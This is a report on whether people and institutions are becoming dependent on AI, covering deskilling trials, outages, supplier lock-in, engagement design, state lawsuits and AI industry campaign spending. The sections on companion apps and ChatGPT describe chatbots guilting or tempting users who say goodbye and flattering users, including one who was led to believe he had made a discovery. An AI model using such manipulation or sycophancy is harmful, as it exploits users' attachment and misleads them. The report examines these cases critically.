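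Several trials have found that AI helps people learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, report that access to AI while learning a new topic raised undergraduates' test scores by 0.25 standard deviations, and the gain was still there a week later. At the University of Minnesota, researchers tested whether law students who used AI early in a project reasoned worse once they lost it, according to Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*. To their surprise, those students did better, as one of the researchers explains in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*

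### Patent lawyers after three months with AI

In *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?*, Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026) gave an AI drafting tool to a random two-thirds of 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms. After 90 days, drafts by lawyers given the tool scored 0.38 standard deviations higher than drafts by those without it.

Everyone then reviewed a patent application without AI. The lawyers who had been using the tool scored an average of 0.32 standard deviations higher than the others, according to The Signal, a newsletter about AI. Most of that advantage came from lawyers who had practised for seven years or more. Juniors who had used the tool did no better on average than those who had not, but more of their scores were either good or poor. Some may have learned from the tool while others let it do the work.

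The trial of 133 patent lawyers is evidence against general deskilling over three months. The result for junior lawyers is much less certain, because only 24 took the unaided test and only seven of those had worked without the tool (*Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과*, 2026, a summary on a Korean programming forum). Of the 133 lawyers, 91 completed the whole study (Nordqvist, 2026, *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*). Google also had an interest in the outcome, since it paid for the study, supplied the tool and employed six of the seven authors (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*).

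Longer-term evidence is less direct. Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming contests, from 2018 to 2025. He could not see who used AI, so he looked for likely signs of it, such as solving more problems on the first attempt. After ChatGPT's release, users with stronger signs improved slightly more slowly, by about 6% of the average gain. He found no significant difference among users who had qualified for elite contests that ban AI. Perhaps those users practised with AI without letting it replace their own effort, but they may also have differed in talent or motivation.

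An employer who sees only work done with AI may not notice which staff are learning. In the logic puzzles in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people's speed with AI overstated how fast they would be without it. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) argues that the important distinction is whether AI replaces or supports a learner's thinking. Most of these trials fit that view, which implies that two firms using the same software for the same hours could end up with very differently skilled staff.

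### Developers who didn't want to work without AI

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, accidentally found signs of reliance on AI while trying to measure how it affects programmers' speed (METR, 2026). In early 2025 it had paid experienced programmers to do some tasks with AI and others without, and found that tasks took 19% longer with AI. That August it started a new experiment with 57 programmers, ten of them from the original group. They listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one.

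This time, recruitment was harder because more developers refused to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks for which AI was not allowed.

Their refusals made the results hard to interpret. The ten returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less, but both estimates were compatible with no speed-up. The true effect was probably larger, since the missing tasks were often those where developers expected AI to help most.

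Some people may also have dropped out because the pay had fallen from $150 an hour to $50, although METR thinks higher expectations of AI mattered more. One developer said that he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take him 20, which shows that he found AI very useful. Another compared working the old way to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. That is closer to dependence, but people who get used to a faster method can usually still use the slower one. To find out whether these developers had become dependent, METR would have had to test whether they were slower without AI than they used to be.

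Even so, a politician would probably find it hard to tell whether this group depends on AI or just finds it useful. People who turn down paid work rather than do half their tasks without a tool would have a strong reason to oppose a ban on it.

### What happened when the tools stopped working

An outage is a better test of dependence than an opinion survey because workers cannot choose which tasks to do without AI. In a call-centre study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025), cited by Yao, an AI assistant suggested replies to customer service agents. When the assistant failed, agents who had been using it still handled chats faster than they had before they got it. They seem to have learned from its suggestions.

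Some investors may rely on chatbots from hour to hour. Cheng, Lin and Zhao found that trading in American shares fell during ChatGPT outages, especially for companies with recent news. But investors do not necessarily lose anything by waiting a few hours to trade.

A longer interruption came in 2023, when ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about four weeks. OpenAI withdrew it after Italy's data protection authority ordered the company at the end of March to stop processing Italians' data. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared programmers in Italy with those in other European countries, using their activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Output in Italy fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Interest in tools for getting around the block also rose.

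A later version of the study, with more than 36,000 users, found that less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code during the block, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The headline 50% fall is therefore a poor guide to how much Italian programmers depended on ChatGPT. The block also came only four months after ChatGPT's launch, before most employers had reorganised any work around it, and determined users could get around the block.

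In the call centre and Italian programmer cases, the people who used to do the work were still there. A firm that has dismissed half a department could suffer far more from the same outage, even if the remaining employees are as skilled as before. To estimate that risk, researchers would need to know how many people could take over a task and for how long.

### What it takes to change supplier

An organisation that can't do without AI might still be able to change its supplier. How hard that is depends on how much of its work it has adapted to one company's product.

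| What has to move | Why it takes time | What makes it easier |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts (written instructions to the model) | Another model may respond differently to the same words | Test cases with known good answers |
| Data | Files and past conversations may sit in the supplier's system | Copies kept elsewhere in a standard format |
| Integrations | Programmers may have built links to email and databases for one supplier | A common interface |
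| Agents (AI that carries out tasks by itself) | Permissions and safety checks may need fresh approval | Permissions and logs under the organisation's own control |
| Staff habits | People have learned one model's strengths and typical mistakes | Regular use of a second supplier |

Using several suppliers helps only if each can take over the important work. A second contract that nobody has tested offers little protection. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, offer more protection because the developer cannot switch off a copy an organisation already has. However, the organisation needs suitable computers or a company to host the model, and may get worse results on difficult tasks.

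Common interfaces reduce the work of rebuilding connections when an organization switches AI models. Anthropic released one called the Model Context Protocol in late 2024, and other major providers adopted it within a year, according to *Agentic AI* (Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck, 2026). An employer that has connected its records through the protocol can use the same connection with a different model, but would still have to check how that model behaves.

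Gamba and colleagues worry about who will control such standards. Anthropic has given the protocol to an industry foundation whose governing board consists of AI platform providers, with no formal place for organisations representing users. They compare this to Google's 2019 redesign of the interface for extensions to its Chrome browser. The new rules limited what ad blockers could do without banning them, and users who wanted the old version's full power had to change browsers. Google said the redesign was for security and speed, and it may have been sincere. A shared interface can make it easier to leave one AI company while making everyone more dependent on a small group of them.

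### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The US Department of Defense learned in 2026 how hard it can be to remove an AI supplier. Anthropic's Claude was already running on the military's classified networks, partly through the software company Palantir. Anthropic refused to let the department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, while the department insisted on using it for any lawful purpose.

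On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out. OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks that night. The Wall Street Journal reported that the military still used Claude in its attack on Iran, which began the next day. A Pentagon memo in March set a 180-day limit for the phase-out and allowed exemptions for critical work with no viable alternative.

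Announcing a replacement took hours, but officials who were eager to be rid of Anthropic still thought they needed months to put one in place. They allowed six months, which may have been more or less than the job required. Security approvals, which a bank or a school would not need, would also account for part of any delay. Lawsuits then made the deadline less useful as a test of how long replacement takes. In late March a federal judge in California blocked the government's measures, and in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate Pentagon designation of the company as a supply-chain risk.

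The Pentagon depended on Claude enough to need a transition, but the government still ordered its removal. The dispute is also weak evidence about restricting AI in general, because the military planned to replace Claude with other AI. If a new law had limited every supplier's model in the same way, switching suppliers would not have helped.

### How few suppliers there are

A 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found that outside companies supplied a third of British financial firms' uses of AI, up from 17% in 2022. The three most common suppliers in each category accounted for 44% of the model providers that firms named, 73% of the cloud providers (which rent out computing power) and 33% of the data providers.

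These percentages measure how often firms named a supplier, not how much money or essential work depended on it. They could also understate concentration. Two banks might buy fraud-detection software from different companies without knowing that both products use the same model. An outage or a change in that model would affect both banks at once, even if each had spread its contracts well.

Figures on government use of AI usually cover contracts. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI agreements worth up to $200 million each. Four suppliers are better than one, but a contract's ceiling does not show which of them an office could use immediately. Spending can also be a misleading measure of dependence, because several AI companies have charged American agencies almost nothing.

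### Is this different from relying on electricity?

A sceptic could say that all this is normal for useful technology. Modern hospitals cannot work without electricity, and nobody thinks they should give it up. Accountants have probably become worse at long division since they got calculators, without much harm to their clients.

This objection is strong. Losing a skill does little harm if the tool is reliable and people rarely need the skill for anything else. Electricity also creates dependence as defined here, because a modern hospital in a blackout is worse off than one built for gas lamps. Societies accept that dependence because it brings enormous benefits, and manage it with backup generators, common voltages and legal duties on power companies.

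AI is harder to back up than electricity. A hospital's lights work the same way whichever company generates the power, but two models may give different answers to the same question. A supplier can also change a model while keeping its name. A power cut is obvious, but a worker who has lost the ability to check an AI's output may not notice when it starts making mistakes. This makes Shen and Tamkin's result on finding errors worrying, even if programmers never again need to write all their code by hand.

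Depending on AI can still be worthwhile. Suppose a benefits office processed 100 applications a day before it had AI and processes 150 with it. If an outage takes it back to 100, it has lost only what the tool added. But if the office has moved staff elsewhere and falls to 60, it processes 40 fewer a day than it did before it had AI. If it recovered steadily to 100 over 30 working days, the total shortfall would be about 600 applications. The AI would have added 12,500 over a year of 250 working days, so the office might reasonably accept that risk.

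The same fall would be much harder to justify at an ambulance dispatch centre, where calls cannot wait. Operational dependence is harmful when the likely damage from losing the tool outweighs the benefit of using it, or when an organisation gets the savings while its patients or clients bear the risk. An outsider trying to distinguish harmful dependence from productive use would need to know how much work was possible before the AI arrived, how much is possible without it now, how long recovery takes and whether the work can be delayed. They could not learn any of this from hours of use or the number of licences an employer has bought.

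## Do AI providers design and price their products for dependence?

A product can make people dependent on it even if nobody at the company planned that. Critics of AI providers often treat three claims as one: a feature makes people use the product more, the provider knew this, and the provider chose the feature for that reason. Experiments can test the first claim. Testing the second usually requires the company's own data or messages, and testing the third requires evidence of how it made the decision.

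Even a well-documented decision can have more than one explanation. Gamba and colleagues describe how YouTube changed its recommendations around 2011–12 to favour videos that people watched for longer over those that got more clicks. Clicks had rewarded misleading titles, so the change may have improved what users saw. Longer viewing also let YouTube show more advertisements, and the company could have had both reasons.

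The evidence for the three claims varies widely between features.

| Feature | Does it increase use? | Did the provider know? | Did it choose the feature for that reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies selected to prolong conversation (Chai) | Yes, in large company tests | Yes | Yes |
| Clinging replies to goodbyes | Yes, for a few minutes | Unclear | Not shown |
| Flattery | Probably | OpenAI had strong hints | Not shown, but OpenAI gave weight to users' approval |
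| Memory | Plausible, with little public evidence | Probably | Not shown, since memory is also useful |
| Personal agents | Too new to tell | Too new to tell | Not shown |
| Free and discounted supply | Yes | Yes | Yes, but so do ordinary introductory offers |

None of this shows dependence by itself, because studies of these features have rarely measured how people fare after losing the product.

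### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, a Harvard Business School working paper (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025), tested how six companion apps responded to 1,200 farewells. The wellbeing app Flourish never tried to keep the user from leaving. The other five tried to 37% of the time on average, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz, with Replika and Character.AI in between.

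Some replies complained that the user was leaving too soon, or said that the companion existed only for the user. Others tempted the user to stay, for example with a selfie the user hadn't seen, or demanded to know where the user was going. A few ignored the goodbye or described grabbing the user's arm.

The researchers then had American adults chat with an AI companion and randomly varied its reply when they said goodbye. The most effective tactic, hinting at something the user would miss, produced up to 14 times as many further messages as a plain farewell. That multiple exaggerates the effect, because people who get a plain farewell have almost no reason to write again. Curiosity and anger explained the extra messages better than enjoyment did, and some participants wrote back only to repeat that they were leaving.

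This is good evidence that the tactics keep people on the app for a few minutes, but not that they keep people for months. Participants said the more coercive replies made them want to stop using the app, so a company that wanted loyal subscribers might do better without those replies.

The study also can't show that any company asked for these replies. Language models learn from fiction, in which lovers often beg each other to stay, and a company could have released a model without checking how it responded to goodbyes. Flourish shows that a company can avoid such replies. A Replika spokesperson told Wired that its companions let users log off easily and encourage breaks (Knight, 2025, *Chatbots Play With Your Emotions to Avoid Saying Goodbye*).

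A paper by Chai's own researchers provides much clearer evidence of intent. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine et al., 2023) describes training a second model to predict which replies would keep a conversation going, using signals such as whether past users had carried on writing. The app generated several possible replies and rejected those with low scores. In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, this made conversations up to 70% longer and increased retention by more than 30%.

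Chai therefore measured the effect, knew about it and wanted it. However, game designers and novelists also want people to keep playing or reading, and the tests did not record whether users had wanted to stop. Of the five apps that tried to keep users who said goodbye, Chai did so least often, so selecting replies for longer conversations does not necessarily produce that tactic.

### Flattery and the GPT-4o update

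Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or praise them more than the facts justify. It can arise by accident, because companies train models partly on people's ratings and people like to hear that they are right. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than other people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, those who got sycophantic advice about a personal conflict trusted the AI more, were more willing to use it again, and were less willing to repair the conflict.

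Those participants stated an intention after a brief exposure and may not have acted on it. In the four-week British trial, people found the friendly AI less appealing as they used it, so flattery may also become less effective over time.

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 is the best-documented decision about sycophancy. Users complained that the model was praising foolish and even dangerous ideas, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened another signal that had kept flattery in check. Small tests with users had gone well. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

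The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) adds that people who tried this version were more likely to come back to ChatGPT each day. OpenAI therefore had evidence that the update increased use and a warning that something was wrong with it, and it gave more weight to the evidence on use. That is not the same as designing flattery to retain users, and the company reversed the update within days.

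The same article reports that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that a newer, safer model was not connecting with users, and set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Most consumer software companies have such targets, but they give employees a reason to overlook a feature that brings people back for the wrong reasons.

### Memory and personal agents

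ChatGPT's memory feature, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, uses details from past conversations in later ones. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI says the feature was on by default and drew users "further and further into engagement". The memory feature is also useful, since someone with a nut allergy does not have to mention it every time she asks for a recipe.

Memory mainly makes it harder to switch to a rival, because the user has to explain herself again. That leaves her no worse off than if she had never used ChatGPT. A user who is attached to a companion could lose more, because a replacement that knows nothing about the past year may seem like a stranger. Memory can also worsen other problems, and OpenAI's account of the April 2025 update acknowledged that memory sometimes increased sycophancy.

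A company that wanted to avoid lock-in would let users export the memories its chatbot has saved about them in a form another chatbot could use. Anthropic began letting users import and export memories in 2025. A newcomer gains when users can easily leave a larger rival, so a better test is whether the market leader makes leaving as easy.

Personal agents could create stronger dependence because they act for users as well as remember information about them. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (December 2026) reports that OpenAI launched its agents, called Dots, in September for customers on more expensive plans, and opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month on 2 December. Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through the accounts a user connects, without waiting for instructions.

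Suppose a Dot handles a man's bills for two years. To change provider, he would have to reconnect his accounts, set new permissions and teach another agent his preferences. If he had to manage without any agent, he might no longer know which bills were due or which insurance policy he had. He would then be worse off than if he had always paid the bills himself, at least until he had sorted out his papers. Dots are only a few months old, so nobody yet knows how often this will happen.

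An agent that spends money can also serve someone other than its user. Gamba and colleagues recount how the company behind the ad blocker Adblock Plus began letting "acceptable" advertisements through by default in 2011 and charged larger advertisers to take part. An AI provider could similarly charge shops for access to the people who use its agents. Gamba and colleagues also found that spam filters made inboxes much better, but users lost any organised way to challenge the filters' rules. People could likewise be very satisfied with their agents but have little say over what the agents do.

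### Free and nearly free AI

AI companies have given away products they normally sell, often to people and institutions that were still forming their habits. These are some of the larger offers announced by the companies and by the US General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies.

| Who gets it | What they get | Price | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| College students in the US and Canada | ChatGPT Plus | Free | Until 31 May 2025 |
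| College students in the US and several other countries | Google AI Pro | Free | 12 months, for those who signed up by 6 October 2025 |
| American schoolteachers | ChatGPT for Teachers | Free | Until June 2027 |
| US federal agencies | ChatGPT Enterprise | $1 per agency | One year from August 2025 |
| US federal agencies | Claude | $1 per agency | One year from August 2025 |
| US federal agencies | Google's Gemini for Government | $0.47 per agency | Until the end of 2026 |
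| US federal agencies | xAI's Grok | $0.42 per agency | 18 months from September 2025 |
| Anyone in India | ChatGPT Go | Free | 12 months, for those who signed up during a promotion that began on 4 November 2025 |
| Customers of the Indian phone company Jio on eligible plans | Google AI Pro | Free | 18 months, starting in late 2025 |

Free trials and student discounts for AI products invite comparison with free cigarettes, which the FDA banned in 2010. A free pack could get a beginner through the unpleasant first cigarettes and leave her with a craving she would pay to relieve. But newspapers, gyms and software companies also offer free trials, and most of their customers can cancel without harm. A student discount may only let someone find out whether a product is any good.

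The definition of dependence helps to separate these cases. Before a user starts, she should pay no more than the product's usefulness to her, which is H − N in the earlier notation. Once she depends on it, the most she should pay to keep it is

H − L = (H − N) + (N − L),

or its usefulness plus her withdrawal cost. Suppose a year of a chatbot is worth $150 to a student, and losing it would cost her another $60 because she never learned to plan an essay alone. A provider that gave her the first year free could charge her up to $210 for the second, if no rival offered her something similar for less.

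A free trial can also raise what a student will pay by showing her how good the product is. To separate this effect from dependence, a researcher could compare students whose free year has just ended with similar students who lost access months ago and have since learned to manage. Both groups know what the chatbot can do, but only the first still has to adjust to working without it. If the first group would pay much more, dependence is a likely reason.

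Renewal prices would also help show whether a provider prices for dependence. If it charged existing customers more than comparable new ones, it would probably be taking advantage of how hard it is to leave. A price rise for everyone could just reflect higher computing costs. In contracts, the warning signs would be a fee for exporting records or a ban on also using a rival's product. An ordinary introductory offer would set the later price in advance and let customers take their data when they leave.

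Automatic renewal is weaker evidence of dependence because people who forget to cancel may hardly use the product. Google's student offer, for example, became a paid subscription unless the student cancelled. The federal and Indian offers are more informative because they end for so many users at about the same time. The first one-year federal deals were due to end in August 2026, and the first free years of ChatGPT Go in November.

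### When heavy use costs the provider money

Unlike a cigarette maker, which earns more from every extra pack, an AI company that charges a flat subscription earns nothing more from an extra message and must pay for the computing power to answer it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that the company was losing money on its $200-a-month plan because subscribers used it more than expected. That August, Anthropic added weekly limits for Claude subscribers, which it expected to affect fewer than 5% of them.

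As a hypothetical example, if a subscription cost $20 a month and each message cost the provider one cent, a customer who sent 500 messages would bring in $15 after computing costs, and one who sent 3,000 would lose the company $10. This is a reason to doubt that providers always want more use, but they could still want dependence, since the most profitable subscriber would be one who sends few messages and cannot bear to cancel.

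Other ways of charging reward heavy use. Business customers often pay by the amount of text a model processes, and advertising earns more when people see more of it. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026. It promised not to optimise for time spent in the app, but it could keep that promise and still pursue a target for daily users.

Character.AI shows that popularity does not guarantee profit. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) cites press reports that it had over 20 million monthly users, who chatted for more than 2 billion minutes a month. Each user averaged about 100 minutes, though some must have used it far more. The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court filing that attributes the bankruptcy to high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities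 and regulatory engagement". Koebler's *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026) reports that the company said its business would have been unsustainable even without the legal problems.

*An Update on Character.ai* (2026) says the company will shut the platform down if it finds no suitable buyer. Millions of people could then lose their companions without any government order. The notice tells users how to export their data and where to find support, which is more help than many companies gave when they changed or withdrew a chatbot.

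### Limits that providers set themselves

Providers have also adopted rules against the dependence that critics accuse them of seeking. ChatGPT has suggested breaks during long sessions since August 2025. That October, OpenAI added a section to its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, telling them not to encourage isolation or emotional reliance. Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude says that reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who wants working code may be content not to learn how to write it, unless she has asked for help improving her skills.

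A model may not follow the rules its provider publishes. In its October 2025 post on sensitive conversations, OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 complied with the company's rules on emotional reliance in 97% of difficult test conversations, up from 50% for the previous version. OpenAI chose the tests and judged the results. Still, the figures suggest that training can quickly reduce violations, and that the company had been offering a model that broke these rules in half of the difficult test conversations.

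Measures that cost the company money are more convincing. OpenAI retired GPT-4o despite its users' protests, but so few people still chose the model that keeping it available may not have been worth the expense. Break reminders cost very little and may not have much effect. TikTok's 60-minute prompt reduced teenagers' daily use by only a minute and a half.

Character.AI gave up more when it barred under-18s from open-ended chats. In The Record's *Kentucky sues Character.AI, alleging it harms children and violates data law*, a company spokesperson said this went much further than the law required. The spokesperson was responding to Kentucky's complaint, which argued that a child could get around the limit with a false birthday and that another feature still let minors set up stories involving explicit relationships and violence. The company acted only after a teenager's death had led to a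 lawsuit.

A new owner can drop a company's voluntary limits. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), 40 attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that a buyer could reverse Character.AI's restrictions on minors. They asked that any sale include protections for children and for users' private conversations.

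### What the states allege

By mid-October 2026, ten American states had sued Character.AI or OpenAI in the cases below. Dependence is only part of these suits, which also concern violence, self-harm, privacy and false promises of safety.

| Case | Court and date | Claim about dependence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky against Character.AI and its founders | Franklin Circuit Court, 8 January 2026 | Human-like characters encourage attachment and put engagement ahead of children's wellbeing | Kentucky filed an unredacted complaint on 7 October, five days before the company's bankruptcy |
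| Florida against OpenAI and Sam Altman | Highlands County Circuit Court, 1 June 2026 | Flattery, memory and suggestions for further conversation promote compulsive use, and reliance weakens thinking | Pending |
| Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia against OpenAI | A separate court in each state, 14 October 2026 | Flattery and imitation of human emotion increase engagement and build dependency | Pending |

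In its original complaint, Kentucky described chatbots "designed to create emotional bonds", but it took those words from a Common Sense Media review. The state also wrote, next to passages it had blacked out, that young people were "extremely addicted", a phrase from a 2024 news headline.

The unredacted version could have revealed what Character.AI knew about this. But the examples from it in *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges* (Horwitz, 2026) are dangerous replies and a user's email to the company's help centre. These are serious safety allegations, but they do not show how the company tried to keep users. It is also unclear how the chats came about.

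The founders' public remarks suggest a different motive. Noam Shazeer said in a 2023 interview that he wanted to build the product and "launch as fast as we can". In that hurry, he may not have studied dependence at all. That could still be negligent, but it differs from Claude Teague's careful thinking about how much nicotine a smoker needed.

Florida goes further and alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to "keep users hooked into conversations by any means". In one of the complaint's examples, ChatGPT persuaded Allan Brooks, a Canadian, that he had made a great mathematical discovery. It told him he needed a paid subscription to develop the theory further, and he bought one. The complaint cites an analysis by Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who found that ChatGPT had flattered Brooks in 91% of its messages. This is strong evidence about one conversation, but it does not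 show how often ChatGPT behaves this way or whether OpenAI wanted it to.

The complaint's broader evidence is weaker than it looks. Florida cites the OpenAI and MIT trial for the finding that heavy users were lonelier, but those users chose how much to talk to the chatbot, so the finding doesn't show that heavy use made them lonelier. The study it cites of teenagers who described signs of addiction relied on posts from people already worried about their use. Florida also states that 83% of AI users in an MIT experiment could not remember a passage they had just written. That figure represents 15 of 18 people in one session, who were asked to quote from their essays.

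Florida quotes some internal OpenAI messages, mostly from press reports and testimony in other cases. Jan Leike, who led a safety team, told the board that "we are prioritizing the product and revenue above all else". The complaint also describes how the company compressed GPT-4o's safety testing into a week to launch before Google. This supports the claim that OpenAI put speed ahead of safety. But no one in the messages says that the company chose memory or flattery to make users dependent. Florida alleges that Altman personally approves ChatGPT's features, so his messages about them would be much better evidence.

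OpenAI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press about Florida's suit (*Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026)). It responded to the later suits by citing its parental controls, break reminders and protections for teenagers, and said that states should make policy for the whole industry rather than for one company (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026)).

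*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) points out that the eight October suits share lawyers and long identical passages, so they are not eight independent investigations. Their main charge is that OpenAI falsely claimed its products were safe, and a state could win on that charge without proving anything about dependence.

The lawsuits may matter more for the documents they bring out. According to *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026), Section 230 delayed cases against social media companies for years, but courts have already rejected that defence for chatbots. Kentucky's outside law firm had a leading role in the opioid and social media cases (Bloomberg Government, *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*), so it knows which documents to request. The most useful would be records of tests that compared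 versions of a feature, the measures used to choose between them, and any warnings that managers overruled.

A settlement could keep those papers private. Character.AI and Google settled the suit over the 14-year-old's death in January 2026, before a jury could see their documents. The states suing OpenAI could insist that its documents be made public, as Minnesota did with the tobacco companies.

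## Is political cover forming around AI?

AI companies keep most of their political planning private, but American election law requires campaign committees to report what they spend. Committees on both sides of the argument over AI regulation have reported spending large sums, and the side that wants less regulation has had poor results.

### Campaign money in the 2026 midterms

A super PAC is an American campaign committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts but cannot give money to candidates. Two networks of super PACs did most of the AI industry's campaigning. One of them, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million and supports light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25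 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its largest donors. An earlier article, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026), reported that the group also aims to punish lawmakers who push for state AI rules.

The other network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network $1 million. The company also gave millions to an associated nonprofit, on condition that none of the money be spent on elections.

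The networks' most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in New York City in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act, a New York law on the most advanced AI models. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety.

Leading the Future thus helped defeat a critic without gaining an obvious ally. Its spending could still have worked as a warning, since a legislator elsewhere might decide not to introduce an AI bill for fear of an $8 million campaign against her, and that decision might never become public. But Bores told The Intercept that the money "really served to elevate the issue of AI", and Lasher's victory suggests that supporting AI safety did a candidate little harm in that district.

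The networks were more cautious in the general election. By late October, only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The most Leading the Future spent on such a race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, and most of the Republicans they backed in the closest races lost. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

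Committees can make such results look better by backing candidates who would have won anyway. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network that AI companies used as a model, said it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. White argues that much of these committees' influence comes from lawmakers' fear of them, and that the November losses have reduced that fear.

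The public record of the spending may also be incomplete. The Intercept found that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A watchdog alleges that this breaks federal disclosure rules. The network did not respond to The Intercept's questions.

Cigarette makers agreed in the 1950s not to compete on safety, and they opposed most restrictions together. AI companies are divided over regulation, and Anthropic, one of the largest, has paid for a campaign in favour of stricter rules. It may also have commercial reasons, since a large company can afford audits that would strain a small rival. Even so, a politician who votes for AI regulation can point to support from within the industry, which few politicians regulating tobacco could do in the 1960s.

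Leading the Future's spending is good evidence that its donors oppose state regulation, but it doesn't show that they plan to make users dependent and then use that dependence to block a law. A company can oppose 50 different sets of rules only because they would be expensive to follow.

### The push to override state laws

Several AI companies want federal preemption to block state regulation, much as tobacco companies used state preemption to block city regulation. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year limit on state AI regulation from a budget bill. By November, Republicans were promoting similar language again (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). Several more attempts have followed, but Congress has not passed a preemption law.

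| Date | Step | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|
| 11 December 2025 | President Trump orders the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and makes states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some broadband money | Puts pressure on states but repeals nothing |
| 20 March 2026 | The White House asks Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | None by itself |
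| 4 June 2026 | Two House members publish a draft that would preempt state AI laws for three years | None unless Congress passes it |
| 1 July 2026 | The Federal Trade Commission seeks comment on a statement that federal rules can override laws like Colorado's | Disputed |
| 23 July 2026 | House members introduce the FRONTIER Act, with narrower preemption | None unless Congress passes it |
| 19 November 2026 | One of the bill's sponsors calls for "floor preemption" | Would let stricter state laws stand |

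The June draft came from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, describes it as an attempt to involve the whole government in overseeing AI. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

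The FRONTIER Act would set national standards for the largest developers. Its sponsors want to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) explains that the bill would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. States could still protect minors, regulate businesses that use AI and enforce general laws such as those against fraud.

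Most state limits on teenagers' use of chatbots would therefore probably survive. The bill is mainly about catastrophic accidents, so it would do little to shield a company from rules on attachment or compulsive use. That could change if courts interpreted "developer" broadly enough to include a company that runs a companion app on its own model.

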